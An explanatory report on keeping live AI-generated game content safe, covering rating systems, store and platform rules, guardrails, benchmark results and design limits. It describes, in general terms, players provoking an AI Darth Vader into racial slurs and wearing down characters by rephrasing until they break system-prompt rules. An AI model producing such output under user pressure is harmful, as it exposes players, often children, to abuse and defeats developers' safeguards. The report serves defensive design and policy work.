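# Keeping AI-Generated Content Safe When It Reaches Users Without Human Review

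## What review before release did, and what live generation changes

Live-generated content is text, speech, images or objects that an AI model makes while a product is running. For example, a video game character can answer a player with lines that nobody wrote in advance. Talking toys, companion chatbots and image generators also produce content live. Users get the result within moments, before the developer (the company or person who builds the model into a product and offers it to users) could review it. Developers therefore need something to replace human review before release.

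AI-generated content can cause several kinds of harm. Some output is illegal to distribute, most clearly sexual material involving children. Some is legal but hateful or sexual, and reaches an audience that did not ask for it. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026) describes how players got an AI Darth Vader in the online game Fortnite to use racial slurs almost as soon as the character launched. Advice can be dangerous, for instance when a character tells a child which cleaning products to mix. A model can infringe someone's rights by reproducing a protected character or song. It can also make false statements about a real, named person, which are hard to catch because they read like any other sentence.

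### What people check before an ordinary game ships

A non-player character (NPC) is a game character that no player controls. It traditionally speaks from a dialogue tree, in which the player picks an option from a menu and the character gives the line a writer attached to that option. Irvin and colleagues point out that such a character cannot leave its script or respond to something the writer did not foresee. An editor can therefore read everything it will ever say. An open-world game can have more than 100,000 lines of dialogue, according to the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents the US games industry. Even so, the script is finite, and a line the editor cuts will never reach players.

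Quality testers then play unfinished versions of the game, called builds, and report what goes wrong. They cannot try every path either. When testers find a fault, they write down the steps that led to it. A programmer follows those steps, sees the same fault and fixes it, and the tester checks that it has gone. This works because the same steps nearly always lead to the same result.

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the industry set up in 1994, assigns most age ratings for games in the United States. ESRB's *Ratings Process* requires the publisher of a boxed game to fill in a questionnaire, supply a video that includes the most extreme content, and disclose relevant material that players cannot unlock. At least three trained raters watch the video, but they do not play the game through. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons: many games last 50 hours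 or more, the board rates hundreds of boxed games a year, and players can take the same situation in many directions. After release, testers play many of the games, and a publisher that held something back can be fined up to $1 million.

Games sold only as downloads get a lighter check. The developer answers a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), and software turns the answers into a rating for each region. Patricia Vance, ESRB's president, told the ESA that no traditional process could have handled hundreds of thousands of products a year. IARC has issued more than 20 million certificates since 2013. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, publishers seeking a rating from PEGI, the European rating system, also fill in a questionnaire, which covers violence, language, sexual content, drugs and gambling, and administrators assign the rating from the answers. Under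 Apple's *Set an app age rating*, the developer completes a questionnaire declaring how often each type of content appears in the app.

Store review comes last. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, compares the developer's answers with the build and the store page. Valve's *Content Survey* requires developers to disclose all adult content in the files they upload, even if no player can reach it. After approval, developers can no longer edit their answers themselves. If new content makes an answer out of date, they have to contact Steam's support staff, summarise the changes and explain how a tester can reach the material.

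Review before release was never complete, even for games in which every word was fixed. It worked because the publisher knew, or could find out, everything in the game. A rater could demand to see the most extreme content and penalize the publisher for omitting any, because all of it already existed in the game's files. Vance says a publisher must resubmit a game when an update changes content relevant to its rating. That rule likewise relies on the content changing only through updates.

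What players say to each other was already a large exception, since no publisher can disclose it in advance. ESRB uses a notice, "Users Interact", to warn of unfiltered content from other users, but under ESRB's *Rating Categories*, such notices do not affect the age rating. In Europe, PEGI (2026) went further in June 2026 and made unrestricted communication one of its classification criteria, so a game's functions can count toward its rating as well as its content. This is probably the nearest precedent for AI characters, though an imperfect one, because a slur from an AI shopkeeper comes from the product itself rather than from another player.

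### Pre-generated and live-generated content

Valve classifies AI content by when it is created. Pre-generated content is anything a developer makes with the help of AI tools during development, and Valve evaluates it like the rest of the game. Live-generated content is anything AI tools create while the game is running. Developers who use it must also describe their safeguards against illegal output.

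It makes sense to distinguish pre-generated content from live-generated content. A studio that uses a model in March to draft 5,000 lines for a game due out in September has six months to read them, and all the older checks still apply, whether a person or a program wrote the first draft. Live generation removes something each check relied on. An editor has no script to read, and a publisher cannot film the most extreme content for the raters because the model has not made it yet. 9to5Mac reports that Apple told developers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they state how often sensitive content appears, but a developer can only estimate that figure, which will depend partly on what users choose to talk about.

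Live generation also makes test results harder to repeat. Developers commonly set language models to pick each word with some randomness, so a tester who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. The model behind a character can also change. In April 2026, Fortnite's AI characters ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) by Epic Games, which makes Fortnite. Epic now says the same feature runs on models it hosts itself. A designer who tested a character only on the first model would know less about how it behaves on the second.

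The persona is the part of an AI character that stays fixed. It is a written description that tells the model which character to play and what that character knows, and a reviewer can read it in a few minutes. But a harmless persona does not guarantee harmless replies. Epic Games gives designers an editing tool that lets them chat with a persona by text or generate replies in bulk, then adjust the wording. This testing is worth doing, but it covers only a sample of what the character might say.

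### One exchange, step by step

Fortnite is a convenient example because Epic has described its system in some detail. Outside designers build their own game worlds, called islands, inside Fortnite. They have been able to publish islands with AI characters since 30 July 2026, the date set in Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). In one of Epic's examples, the player must persuade a character before the city gates will open. An exchange with that character would go roughly like this.

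1. The player says into a microphone, "I've won ten matches. Let me in."
2. The speech becomes text. In some designs a separate speech-recognition program does this; in others the language model takes in the audio directly.
3. The game adds what the player did not say: the persona (a suspicious old guard, loyal to the king), the current game state (this player has in fact won four matches) and the conversation so far.
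4. The model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one.
5. A voice model turns the reply into speech, and the player hears the guard refuse.

At step 4 the model can produce what Epic Games calls structured outputs as well as dialogue. Designers can define an output such as a mission status, which the game's code uses to decide whether the gates open. A player who talks the guard into something absurd may therefore change the game as well as the conversation. Designers can also add or remove instructions during play, so the text that reaches the model forty minutes into play may differ a good deal from the text they tested.

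The player's own words are part of that text. In a scripted game, the player chooses among lines the writer prepared. Here the player supplies part of the model's input, so a player who wants the guard to swear can keep rephrasing until it does. Fortnite clears the conversation after each round, but other AI characters can remember a player between sessions, so something said last week may affect a reply today.

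### Four places where a check can sit

The first place to check is the player's input, before the model has produced anything. A check there can stop a plain request for a bomb recipe with very little computation. However, it can't catch a bad answer to an innocent question, and it can miss a request spread over several turns, none of which looks harmful by itself.

Next, the model provider, the company that supplies the model, trains it to decline certain requests, and the developer can add instructions such as "never talk about real people". Both influence every reply without a separate checking step. But they only make the intended behavior more likely, and a persona may work against them. For example, a developer who writes a cruel villain is asking for some of what the training discourages.

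An output check lets the developer judge the actual words of a reply before the player hears them, instead of guessing from the question what they will be. The player has to wait while the check runs. The developer can avoid that wait by letting the voice begin a sentence while the model is still finishing it, but then the player hears the first half before the check is complete.

The last place to check a reply is after display, when any effect on that player has already happened. A check at that point can only find bad replies and help prevent more of them. A Fortnite player can report an AI character through the game's menu, which sends Epic Games a text log of the conversation. Epic otherwise keeps no transcripts, which is good for privacy but leaves reviewers no text to examine when nobody reports a bad reply.

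Such safeguards are commonly called guardrails, a term for any measure outside the model that limits what reaches the user. Examples include filters on replies and blocks on certain questions. The model's trained tendency to refuse is not a guardrail, although it often serves the same purpose. Many guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a second model that only labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. The classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks content that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer.

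### A million replies a day

In a hypothetical game, characters give 1,000,000 replies a day, and 1 in 10,000 would be unacceptable if nothing filtered it. The game would produce 100 unacceptable replies every day, though most players would never see one.

Suppose the developer had a diligent reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen replies a day, a thousandth of the total. The reviewer could expect to find a bad one about every ten days. On roughly nine days out of ten, the reviewer would find nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that the characters' replies were acceptable. Between discoveries, about 1,000 unacceptable replies would have reached players.

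Hiring more reviewers does not make this method workable. At the same pace, one person could finish a 100,000-line script in 100 working days, but this game generates ten times that much text every day. Reading all of it would take 1,000 reviewers every day for as long as the game stayed online, and they would have to approve each reply while a player waited. Reading a random sample is useful for estimating how often things go wrong, but it is nearly useless for stopping particular replies.

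So a program has to do most of the blocking, and it can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of bad outputs it lets through, which in this game is a share of the 100. Its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs it blocks. That share is taken from the other 999,900, so even a tiny rate can spoil many harmless conversations. Developers need to report both rates to show how well the filter works.

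The reviewer and the average of 1 in 10,000 both reveal little about what a determined player could cause. To find that out, developers use red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the product produce bad output. A red team might find wording that gets the gatekeeper to say something vile within an hour, without changing the game's average rate. Any player could find the same wording and share it with the others.

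## What game stores and platforms require

Developers have to satisfy a store or platform before players can interact with an AI character. The rules differ mainly because of who runs the model. Valve does not run the models in the games it sells on Steam, so it relies on asking developers questions. Roblox and Epic Games supply models and can filter the replies. Apple and Google, which sell apps of every kind, have added a few rules about AI to their general ones.

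### Steam

Every Steam developer fills in a three-part content survey, and one part covers generative AI. In that part, Valve asks developers whose games generate AI content live to describe the guardrails that keep the AI from producing illegal content.

That survey question covers only illegal output, so in many countries a developer could answer it fully without mentioning racial slurs or dangerous advice. Valve's ordinary content rules still apply to live output, but developers do not have to explain in their answer how they will enforce those rules.

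Developers also promise Valve, in the Steam Distribution Agreement, that their games will contain nothing illegal or infringing. For a studio whose game uses a live model, this promise includes text the model has not yet generated.

Valve reworded Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. Until then, developers had to declare anything made with AI tools, including code. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, they now declare pre-generated material only if it appears in marketing or if it ships with the game and players consume it. Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use* quotes Valve as saying that efficiency gains from AI-powered tools "are not the focus of this section". The main yes-or-no question, reproduced in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, also covers the store page and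 community assets. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*, developers must separately state whether the game uses AI to create images, audio, text or other content during play.

Valve was slower to update its public documentation, which in March 2026 still required developers to declare code made with AI tools. Both the documentation and the new form still require developers to describe their guardrails for live generation. The form's new wording therefore helped studios that use coding assistants but changed little for studios with AI characters.

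Players can report illegal live-generated content with a button Valve has added to the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game. Valve's staff assess the reports. *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, a 2024 interview from PRV, Sweden's intellectual property office, reports that developers must also let players flag harmful content in the game and must then remove it, or risk losing their place on Steam.

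Removing a spoken reply does little good once the player has heard it. Reporting also works poorly for the players most likely to encounter bad output, since someone who deliberately got a character to say a slur has little reason to report it.

Valve's one outright ban on live generation covers adult-only sexual content. It accepts games that contain such content, but it currently will not ship any that generate it live, because of the legal risk and the risk to customers. A reviewer can check that the finished images in a game show adults, but not images the model has yet to generate. Valve therefore does not accept a description of guardrails as enough for this content, where the legal risk is highest.

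### Roblox

Roblox is an online platform where users build games for one another, and many of its players are children. Under Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*, a developer's duties depend on whose model the game uses.

If a developer uses Roblox's own generators, Roblox moderates all inputs and outputs and withholds whatever breaks its standards. It instructs its model to keep output suitable for all ages, even in games for older players. However, games labeled as having mild violence or higher can generate weapons. Roblox does not punish a player whose innocent request produces a bad result.

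A developer who uses another company's model is responsible for whatever it delivers to players. The output must suit the game's maturity label. Text must pass through Roblox's chat service in both directions so that the developer cannot bypass the platform's safety measures.

In Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API*, the company told developers they would not be responsible for abusive output unless they had programmed or prompted the model to produce it. This was sensible because a developer who writes an ordinary persona controls neither Roblox's model nor its filter. But Roblox does not repeat the promise in its current rules, so developers should not rely on it. During the beta, Roblox also asked developers to show each reply only to the player who had prompted it, which limits how many people one bad reply can reach.

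Roblox's most unusual rule concerns what it calls extended interaction, meaning open-ended AI conversation or AI conversation remembered between sessions. A game falls into this category if it meets either of these tests:

- Its main theme or purpose is for players to interact continuously with an AI character, without a time limit.
- It saves the context of a player's conversations with the AI and loads it again in later sessions.

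Roblox requires a Restricted label, which shuts out everyone under 18, on games that offer open-ended conversation with AI or have AI characters that remember earlier sessions. Its example of open-ended conversation is a game titled "Your AI friend". The memory rule covers even an ordinary game with a single AI character, available for only a few minutes at a time, if that character can refer back to an earlier session.

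The label is practical to apply before release because a reviewer can check whether a game stores conversations without predicting the AI's replies. It may leave a gap, though. A child could spend three hours talking to the blacksmith in a fantasy game, but if the game is mainly about fighting and the blacksmith forgets everything afterwards, the game meets neither test. Roblox's general description, which includes games that "can be used to" hold continuous conversations, might still cover it.

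Other AI features do not raise a game's label, but developers must declare any feature that lets a player trigger a response from a model, even through avatar movement. Players must see a notice that they are talking to an AI at the start and throughout the session. The game must also direct them to authoritative sources for medical or professional advice, and the AI must encourage anyone who mentions self-harm to seek support.

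### Fortnite

Epic added rule 1.22 on 16 April 2026, according to Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026). The rule requires personas, prompts and character designs to follow all of Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), and personas to suit their island's content rating. One sub-rule bans personas meant to give medical or mental health guidance. Another bans personas that play a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion. A third bans attempts to get around Epic's safety systems, for instance by writing a persona that bypasses the company's content restrictions.

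Epic's penalties start with a warning. It can also make an island harder to find, disable it, or take away the designer's right to publish. For severe or repeated offenses, Epic can permanently ban the account or stop it from earning money. A banned user may also lose games and purchases.

Rule 1.22 mostly concerns what the designer writes. That makes sense, because Epic Games puts its own safety layers on top of the model, and the persona is the part that a reviewer can read. But Epic's general content rules apply to everything on an island, including audio, and they ban any reference to alcohol. If a designer writes a cheerful innkeeper without mentioning drink, and the innkeeper offers a player some ale, the reply breaks the rules even though the persona doesn't. Epic tells designers that "your island is your responsibility", which suggests that the designer is responsible for the reply,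 although Epic is in the better position to stop it.

### Apple and Google Play

Apple's age-rating questionnaire covers chatbots, as the previous section described. Since November 2025, Apple's review guidelines have also required an app to get permission before it shares personal data with another company's AI. A game that sends a player's voice to an outside model provider would probably need the player's permission. These two rules deal with age and privacy, and a developer can meet both without explaining how the game prevents bad replies from reaching players.

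Google announced a policy on AI-generated content for Google Play in October 2023. It makes developers responsible for what their apps generate and requires them to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Developers should use the reports to improve their filtering. As announced, the policy covered chatbots that are a central feature of an app, so a game with one AI-driven shopkeeper may have fallen outside it. In June 2024 Google also advised developers to test their models thoroughly and document the tests, because it might ask to see them. That is closer to a request for proof than anything Valve, Roblox or Epic asks of developers in the rules above.

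### Age ratings for content that does not exist yet

Valve uses Steam developers' answers to the first part of its survey to generate ratings for several regions. Fortnite designers must obtain a rating through IARC and disclose relevant content accurately. On both platforms, a developer whose game includes an AI character can declare only what the character is supposed to say.

Epic requires the persona to stay within the rating that the designer gets for the island. The rating is accurate only if the guardrails work, so a parent who sees "Teen" is relying on a filter that IARC's questionnaire does not test.

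The alternative is to rate the feature instead of the words. Roblox does this by requiring an over-18 label for extended interaction. PEGI's new criterion on unrestricted communication follows similar reasoning, and a ratings board could extend it to conversation with an AI.

Rating boards also have labels for products whose content varies too much to describe precisely. Fortnite as a whole has an ESRB rating of Teen for "Diverse Content", while PEGI gives it an exclamation mark instead of an age rating, meaning that parental guidance is recommended. These labels accurately reflect the uncertainty but give parents little information to act on.

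Rating the feature is probably the better approach for live generation, because a board can verify a feature before release. But these ratings are coarse. On Roblox, a mild-mannered quest giver who remembers a child's name gets the same over-18 label as a game built around an AI friend.

### The rules side by side

| Platform or board | What the developer must disclose | What the developer must prevent | Who answers for a bad output | What evidence the developer supplies |
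|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Live generation, and AI-made content that players consume | Illegal or infringing content; live adult-only sexual content; other breaches of Steam's content rules | The developer | A description of guardrails, and a build for review |
| Roblox, using its own models | Any feature that triggers a response from a model; extended interaction | Prompts that seek violations; access by under-18s to extended interaction | Roblox filters the output; its beta terms excused developers who had not prompted for a violation | Questionnaire answers |
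| Roblox, using another company's model | The same | Output that breaks Roblox's standards or exceeds the game's label | The developer | Questionnaire answers |
| Fortnite | Content relevant to the island's age rating | Personas that break rule 1.22; content above the permitted rating | The designer answers for the island; Epic filters the replies | IARC questionnaire answers |
| Apple's App Store | How often sensitive content appears, counting chatbots; sharing of personal data with outside AI | Sharing that data without permission | The developer | Questionnaire answers |
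| Google Play (2023–24 policy) | Test records, if Google asks | Offensive or prohibited output | The developer | Possibly test records |
| ESRB, PEGI and IARC | Content relevant to the rating | Misleading declarations | The publisher | Questionnaire answers, plus video for ESRB's boxed games |

### Describing a guardrail and showing that it works

Suppose a developer tells Valve, "A safety classifier screens every reply for sexual content involving minors." The statement could be true whether the classifier missed 1% of such content or 40%. Valve would not learn whether anyone had tested the classifier in German, or with the villain's persona loaded. The statement would also stay true if the model provider replaced the model a month after release, so the developer might see no reason to tell Valve about the change.

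Under Valve's *Review Process*, reviewers install each game on a wiped machine before release, check that it launches, and confirm that it has the features and languages listed on its store page. Developers can supply save files that take reviewers directly to specific content. None of these checks involves trying to make an AI character misbehave.

A reviewer is unlikely to see a bad reply by chance. In the previous section's hypothetical game, where 1 reply in 10,000 was unacceptable, a reviewer who got 200 replies from the characters would have about a 2% chance of seeing a bad one.

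So a description is not evidence that a guardrail works, but it still has some use. The developer has to think about the problem before release, and Valve gets a statement it can hold the developer to if complaints arrive. But developers often put little effort into what they write about AI. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz read the public disclosures of 400 AI-labelled games that had sold poorly and found that 35% were a single line of ten words or fewer. An earlier analysis of 584 disclosures, summarized in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026), found that they ranged from vague phrases to detailed explanations. Both analyses covered the disclosures shown to shoppers, and developers may take more care over their answers to Valve about guardrails.

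When Roblox and Epic check AI replies with their own filters, they do not have to rely on a developer's assurance that the replies are safe. Players still have to trust the companies, because neither states in its rules how often its filters miss unsafe replies. Players got Epic's own Darth Vader character to use slurs almost immediately after its release.

### How many Steam games generate content live

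There seems to be no recent public count of games that generate content live. The usual figures also include games with pre-generated art, voices and text. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* lists 18,890 released games with a disclosure, 13.3% of those it checked. For games released so far in 2026, the share is 41.0%. In November 2026, it was 53%, or 2,790 of a record 5,253 new games, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

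The only separate figure for live generation is old and informal. In April 2024, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News counted about 99 live-generating listings among roughly 1,354 with AI disclosures, or 7%. The count included demos and add-ons. PC Gamer's *The boffin behind Valve's Steam Labs* describes one such game, AI Roguelite, which creates text, images and sound effects during play. fragwyz checked the store pages of 53,597 games released between mid-2023 and mid-2026 and calls games built around AI a "tiny minority" of the roughly 9,400 with a disclosure.

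All these counts depend on developers' honesty. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) treats disclosure figures as minimums because enforcement is loose, and Bazzaz and Cooper found players complaining about AI content that developers had not declared. fragwyz found that 22% of AI games with significant revenue had added the label after release, many of them around the time of Valve's January 2026 rewording of the rule. That suggests developers respond when Valve draws attention to the rule.

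### The case for lighter rules and the case for stricter ones

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic, which runs a store that competes with Steam, wants Steam's AI labels removed. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, reports his complaint that the label is a "Scarlet Letter" that makes it much harder for a developer to succeed. Sweeney has also argued that AI will soon be part of nearly all game production, in which case buyers would learn very little from a label.

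There is some evidence that AI-labelled games do worse with players. Bazzaz and Cooper collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews and compared AI-labelled games with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which conventional algorithms build levels or worlds. Reviewers recommended the AI-labelled games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3% of the time. A gap remained after they controlled for price, early-access status and playing time. But they did not control for quality, and a game with careless art might get bad reviews with or without a label.

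In a smaller, less conclusive study, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI. The rate was 22.3% for labelled games and 17.2% for unlabelled ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 19 unlabelled games, and the word list included terms such as "lazy", which players also use about games made without AI.

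Neither study separates live generation from other uses of AI, and most of the complaints that Bazzaz and Cooper quote concern art, voices and writing that players thought careless. One of the approving comments they quote is from a player who thought AI suited the part of a king who mocks players for telling dull stories. Resentment of AI art is therefore a weak reason not to ask how a developer controls a talking character.

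There are better arguments for keeping the guardrail question undemanding. A two-person studio may not be able to afford an outside audit, and a rule that names a particular filter could be out of date within a year. Valve acknowledges in its survey guidance that AI in games is changing fast, and invites developers to point out what it has overlooked. GamesRadar+'s *Valve acknowledges Steam's AI problem* reports that Valve has also said it does not want to tell developers which tools to use. Reviewers are busy too. Dent (2026) reports in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that Valve changed its procedures in November 2026 to clear a backlog of approvals.

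People who work in games mostly support AI disclosure. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz in which 88.4% were in favor. Close to half disagreed with Valve's decision to limit disclosure to content that players consume. But wider disclosure would mostly tell buyers more about how studios work, and would not make an AI character any safer.

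The stronger case for tightening the rules is limited to live generation, because reviewers cannot see that content during the usual review. Valve could leave the rules for pre-generated content as they are and ask developers of live-generating games to report how many replies they tested, on which version of the model, how many bad replies got through, and how many acceptable ones the filter blocked. Google's advice about keeping test records suggests that a store can ask for these results without running the tests itself.

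Relatively few developers would have to do the extra work. If the 7% share from 2024 still held, about 200 of November's 5,253 new games would have needed to supply results. That estimate relies on one commenter's count, but even if the true number were twice as high, the rule would affect fewer than one new game in ten. A dishonest developer could invent the figures, but Valve could catch some false ones by repeating a few of the tests. It cannot check a one-sentence description of a filter that way.

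## Limiting what the product is able to generate

A developer's first design decision is how much freedom to give the model. If a game cannot produce a certain sentence, nobody has to filter or report it. But freedom is the main reason to put a model in a game, so every limit takes something away from the player.

### Four degrees of freedom

In the most restrictive design, writers give a game character, such as a guard at the city gates, 300 lines, and the model only picks the one that best fits what the player has just said. An editor can read all 300 lines, but the model can still pick one that is wrong for the situation. "Of course, friend!" is usually harmless, but not when the player has just asked whether some ethnic group deserves to die. The guard also soon repeats himself, and he can't respond specifically to details the writers didn't foresee.

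A template gives the model slightly more freedom. The writers supply a sentence such as "Bring me [number] [item] from [place]", and the model fills the gaps. With 10 numbers, 20 items and 15 places there are 3,000 possible sentences, few enough for an editor to read. Some will be nasty by accident. For example, the model could combine "fingers", written for a necromancer's shopping list, with "the orphanage". If a gap accepts free text, such as a nickname for the player, the model can write anything there. The player gets more variety, but the guard's lines sound formulaic.

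In a looser design, the model writes the guard's speech freely but can trigger only game actions from a fixed list. Developers do this with structured output, which is fixed-format data that the game's code reads alongside the speech. The guard can open the gates or keep them shut, but he can't hand over the royal treasury because the game has no code for that. He may still open the gates for the wrong person, or promise to escort the player to the king and then not do it.

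In the least restrictive design, the character can say anything. The player loses nothing except perhaps a coherent story, but every kind of harm is possible, from slurs to false statements about real people.

The last two designs carry the same risk of offensive speech. Structured output limits what a reply can do to the game, so a developer who presents it to Valve as a guardrail is mostly describing a defense against cheating. The player still hears whatever the model writes.

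### Structured output in Fortnite

Epic's tool for AI characters in Fortnite, called conversations, combines unscripted speech with structured output. The designer writes a persona for the character. Epic sets no limit on the number of facts in the persona and advises designers to anticipate questions such as "Why are you here?" Designers who want a fixed script can still use an older tool, the Conversation device, and set the responses by hand.

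Epic Games' *Drive Gameplay with Structured Output in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* explains how to connect the character to the game:

1. The designer defines a set of fields. Each holds a whole number, a decimal, a true-or-false value, a choice from a fixed list, or text.
2. The designer describes each field in plain English and writes a description of when the model should fill them in.
3. The model returns values for the fields along with its reply.
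4. The designer's code receives the values and acts on them.

A field limited to a fixed list of "open" and "shut" allows only two outcomes, while a text field can hold anything. Designers can show a text field's contents on a billboard or in a pop-up window, which gives bad text a second route to the player.

A value can also have the right type and still be wrong. In one example, Epic Games asks the model how many times it has spoken to the player, which ordinary code could count exactly. In another, from *Create a Persona in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, Epic asks for the current time, although a language model has no clock of its own.

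In a better example from the same guide, a character guards part of the game with a password or riddle, and the designer's code checks the player's progress before the character grants access. The city gates could work this way too. A level 2 player might persuade the guard, but the gates would stay shut if the code also required level 10.

### Why an instruction is weaker than code

The designer could instead write "never open the gates to anyone below level 10" in the persona. That is easier, but the model receives the persona and the player's words as one stream of text. Training makes the model likely, but not certain, to prioritize the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. A line of code that compares the player's level with 10 gives the same answer however persuasive the player is.

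*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how often 32 model configurations kept to a rule in the system prompt when a user request conflicted with it. On average, they did so 84.6% of the time, compared with a 96.6% success rate when nothing conflicted. Among the 12 configurations described in detail, the averages ranged from 60.4% to 98.3%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but games often use smaller and faster ones.

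The results also varied with the kind of rule. Models stayed on permitted topics 97.1% of the time but obeyed a ban on using any tools (functions the model can call, such as a search or a purchase) only 53.2% of the time. A developer can enforce that ban perfectly by not connecting any tools, but code can't easily recognize topics. It therefore makes sense to enforce rules about actions in code and to put rules about subject matter in the prompt, with a filter as a backup.

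Even 97.1% is not very high when players can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, a player would have about an even chance of getting the character off topic within 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Testing a character only with cooperative players can hide how often it breaks its rules when players push against them. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), all eight models followed a rule at least 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of replies, depending on the model.

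Specific wording improves a model's compliance with rules. McCauley and colleagues raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on one set of rules by adding clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports no improvement from a general plea to follow instructions. In the same experiments, one persona prompt made a small model, Qwen3-8B, significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on a larger one. Designers therefore need to test their rules with the persona their product will use.

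Models also get worse at following rules as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations of 50 turns and checked whether 11 models kept following users' rules, such as "All responses must be snarky". The best performer was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model Epic was using in April, but even its accuracy fell by up to 12% in the easier settings. It fell by 25% when the model had three rules to follow from the start, and by 40% when the rules arrived one after another.

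These rules concerned style and format and came from the user, so the figures don't measure how often a character would break a safety rule. But Fortnite designers can add instructions during play, much as the researchers did in the hardest setting. Accuracy recovered when a new rule replaced an old one. So if a guard character has just learned of the king's death, the designer may do better to rewrite the guard's persona than to keep adding to it.

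### Topics, length, memory and access

A developer can tell a character to discuss only the game's world. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), every model was unreliable at refusing questions outside its assigned purpose, though short additions to the prompt helped substantially. The 97.1% in McCauley and colleagues' later test is more encouraging, but the two tests used different models and questions. A topic limit also doesn't prevent harmful content within the topic, such as a guard character's hateful remarks about the people of a neighboring kingdom.

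Short replies leave less room for dangerous detail, such as the steps of a recipe, but they can still contain a slur. Epic Games suggests that designers who want brief answers write a limit, such as ten words, into the character's persona. The model may exceed this limit because it is only an instruction. A cap in code would always hold, but it would sometimes cut the character off mid-sentence.

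Epic Games enforces some limits in software. Its code reference lists separate errors for prompts that exceed a character limit, time out, fail moderation or run into throttling, a limit on how often the game can call the model. In July, Epic also warned designers that it might introduce rate limits as usage grew. It was concerned about capacity, but a rate limit would also slow down a player trying one wording after another.

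A cap on the number of turns would end a conversation before the model drifted too far from its instructions. Fortnite gets some of this benefit by clearing the conversation after each round. A player who has spent ten minutes wearing down the guard has to start again, because the model keeps only the persona and the designer's instructions. This also means the guard can't greet a returning player by name. The model can still drift during a long round.

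Epic's characters respond only in English, and structured output must be in English too, so Epic has to test and filter one language instead of dozens. The restriction also keeps many of Fortnite's players from using the feature, or at least from using it comfortably.

Epic also limits who the characters can be. It supplies voices and personas for 36 Fortnite characters and has locked 17 of them, including Peely, a walking banana, so that designers can't edit them. The lock prevents a designer from rewriting Peely as a bigot, but a player can still try to provoke him. For characters that designers write themselves, Epic relies on rule 1.22 and its own safety layers.

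Brand islands, which designers build around established brands, can't use conversations at all. Epic gives no reason, but other companies may not want AI characters speaking under their names after Epic's Darth Vader character used slurs.

Epic opened the feature in stages. From 16 April 2026, designers could build and test characters but not publish them. The first public islands followed on 30 July. Children need a parent's permission to talk to the characters.

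Epic Games replaced Google's Gemini with models it hosts itself, so it now controls when they change and can repeat its tests before an update reaches players. But as of November 2026, Epic's FAQ doesn't name the models, so designers can't look up independent results for them, as they could for Gemini.

### A teammate built for one job

PUBG Ally is an AI teammate that the South Korean publisher Krafton built for its shooting game PUBG: Battlegrounds. It collects equipment, fights and talks alongside a single player. Krafton released it as a two-week public beta in June 2026.

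Two members of the team told Nvidia, the chipmaker whose technology Ally uses, that they began by deciding what Ally would not handle. They limited it to one map and one mode, and sorted the game's items into those Ally can use, those it can only recognize, and those that don't exist in that map and mode.

A small language model interprets the player's requests and writes the speech for Ally, an AI teammate in PUBG. A behavior tree, a conventional program for choosing a character's actions, handles movement and aiming. The language model can request an action, but the behavior tree carries it out. According to Nvidia's *PUBG Ally AI Teammate Beta Available Now*, the developers had to revise the boundary between the two systems many times.

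Krafton's team also tied what Ally says about the match to the game's data. Before telling the player how many bullets it has left, the model is supposed to fetch the number from the game engine. In addition to prompting the small model to do this, the developers trained it on example responses from a larger model, which they had given a detailed specification of the map, the items and Ally's abilities. Such training can make a behavior more reliable than an instruction does, but the small model can still give a number without looking it up.

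Ally is much less restricted in small talk, and it remembers players' names and personal details between matches. Roblox would give a game an over-18 label for that memory alone.

For conversation, Krafton depends on training and what it calls real-time safeguards. Its *Safe and Responsible AI, Ally* (2026) describes training Ally to stay neutral on politics and religion and to refuse help with real crimes. Krafton also trained Ally to distinguish talk about combat from real threats, because a teammate in a shooting game has to accept instructions like "kill the one behind the tree." Krafton admits that some replies may still fall outside its guidelines.

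Ally runs on the player's own computer, and Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that it does not learn while people play. Players therefore get the model that Krafton tested until the next update, but its knowledge goes out of date. tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live* warned players that Ally might not understand equipment added after May. The beta also required a fairly powerful Nvidia graphics card, so few people could use Ally. It switched off voice chat with other players, so a bad reply would normally reach only one person.

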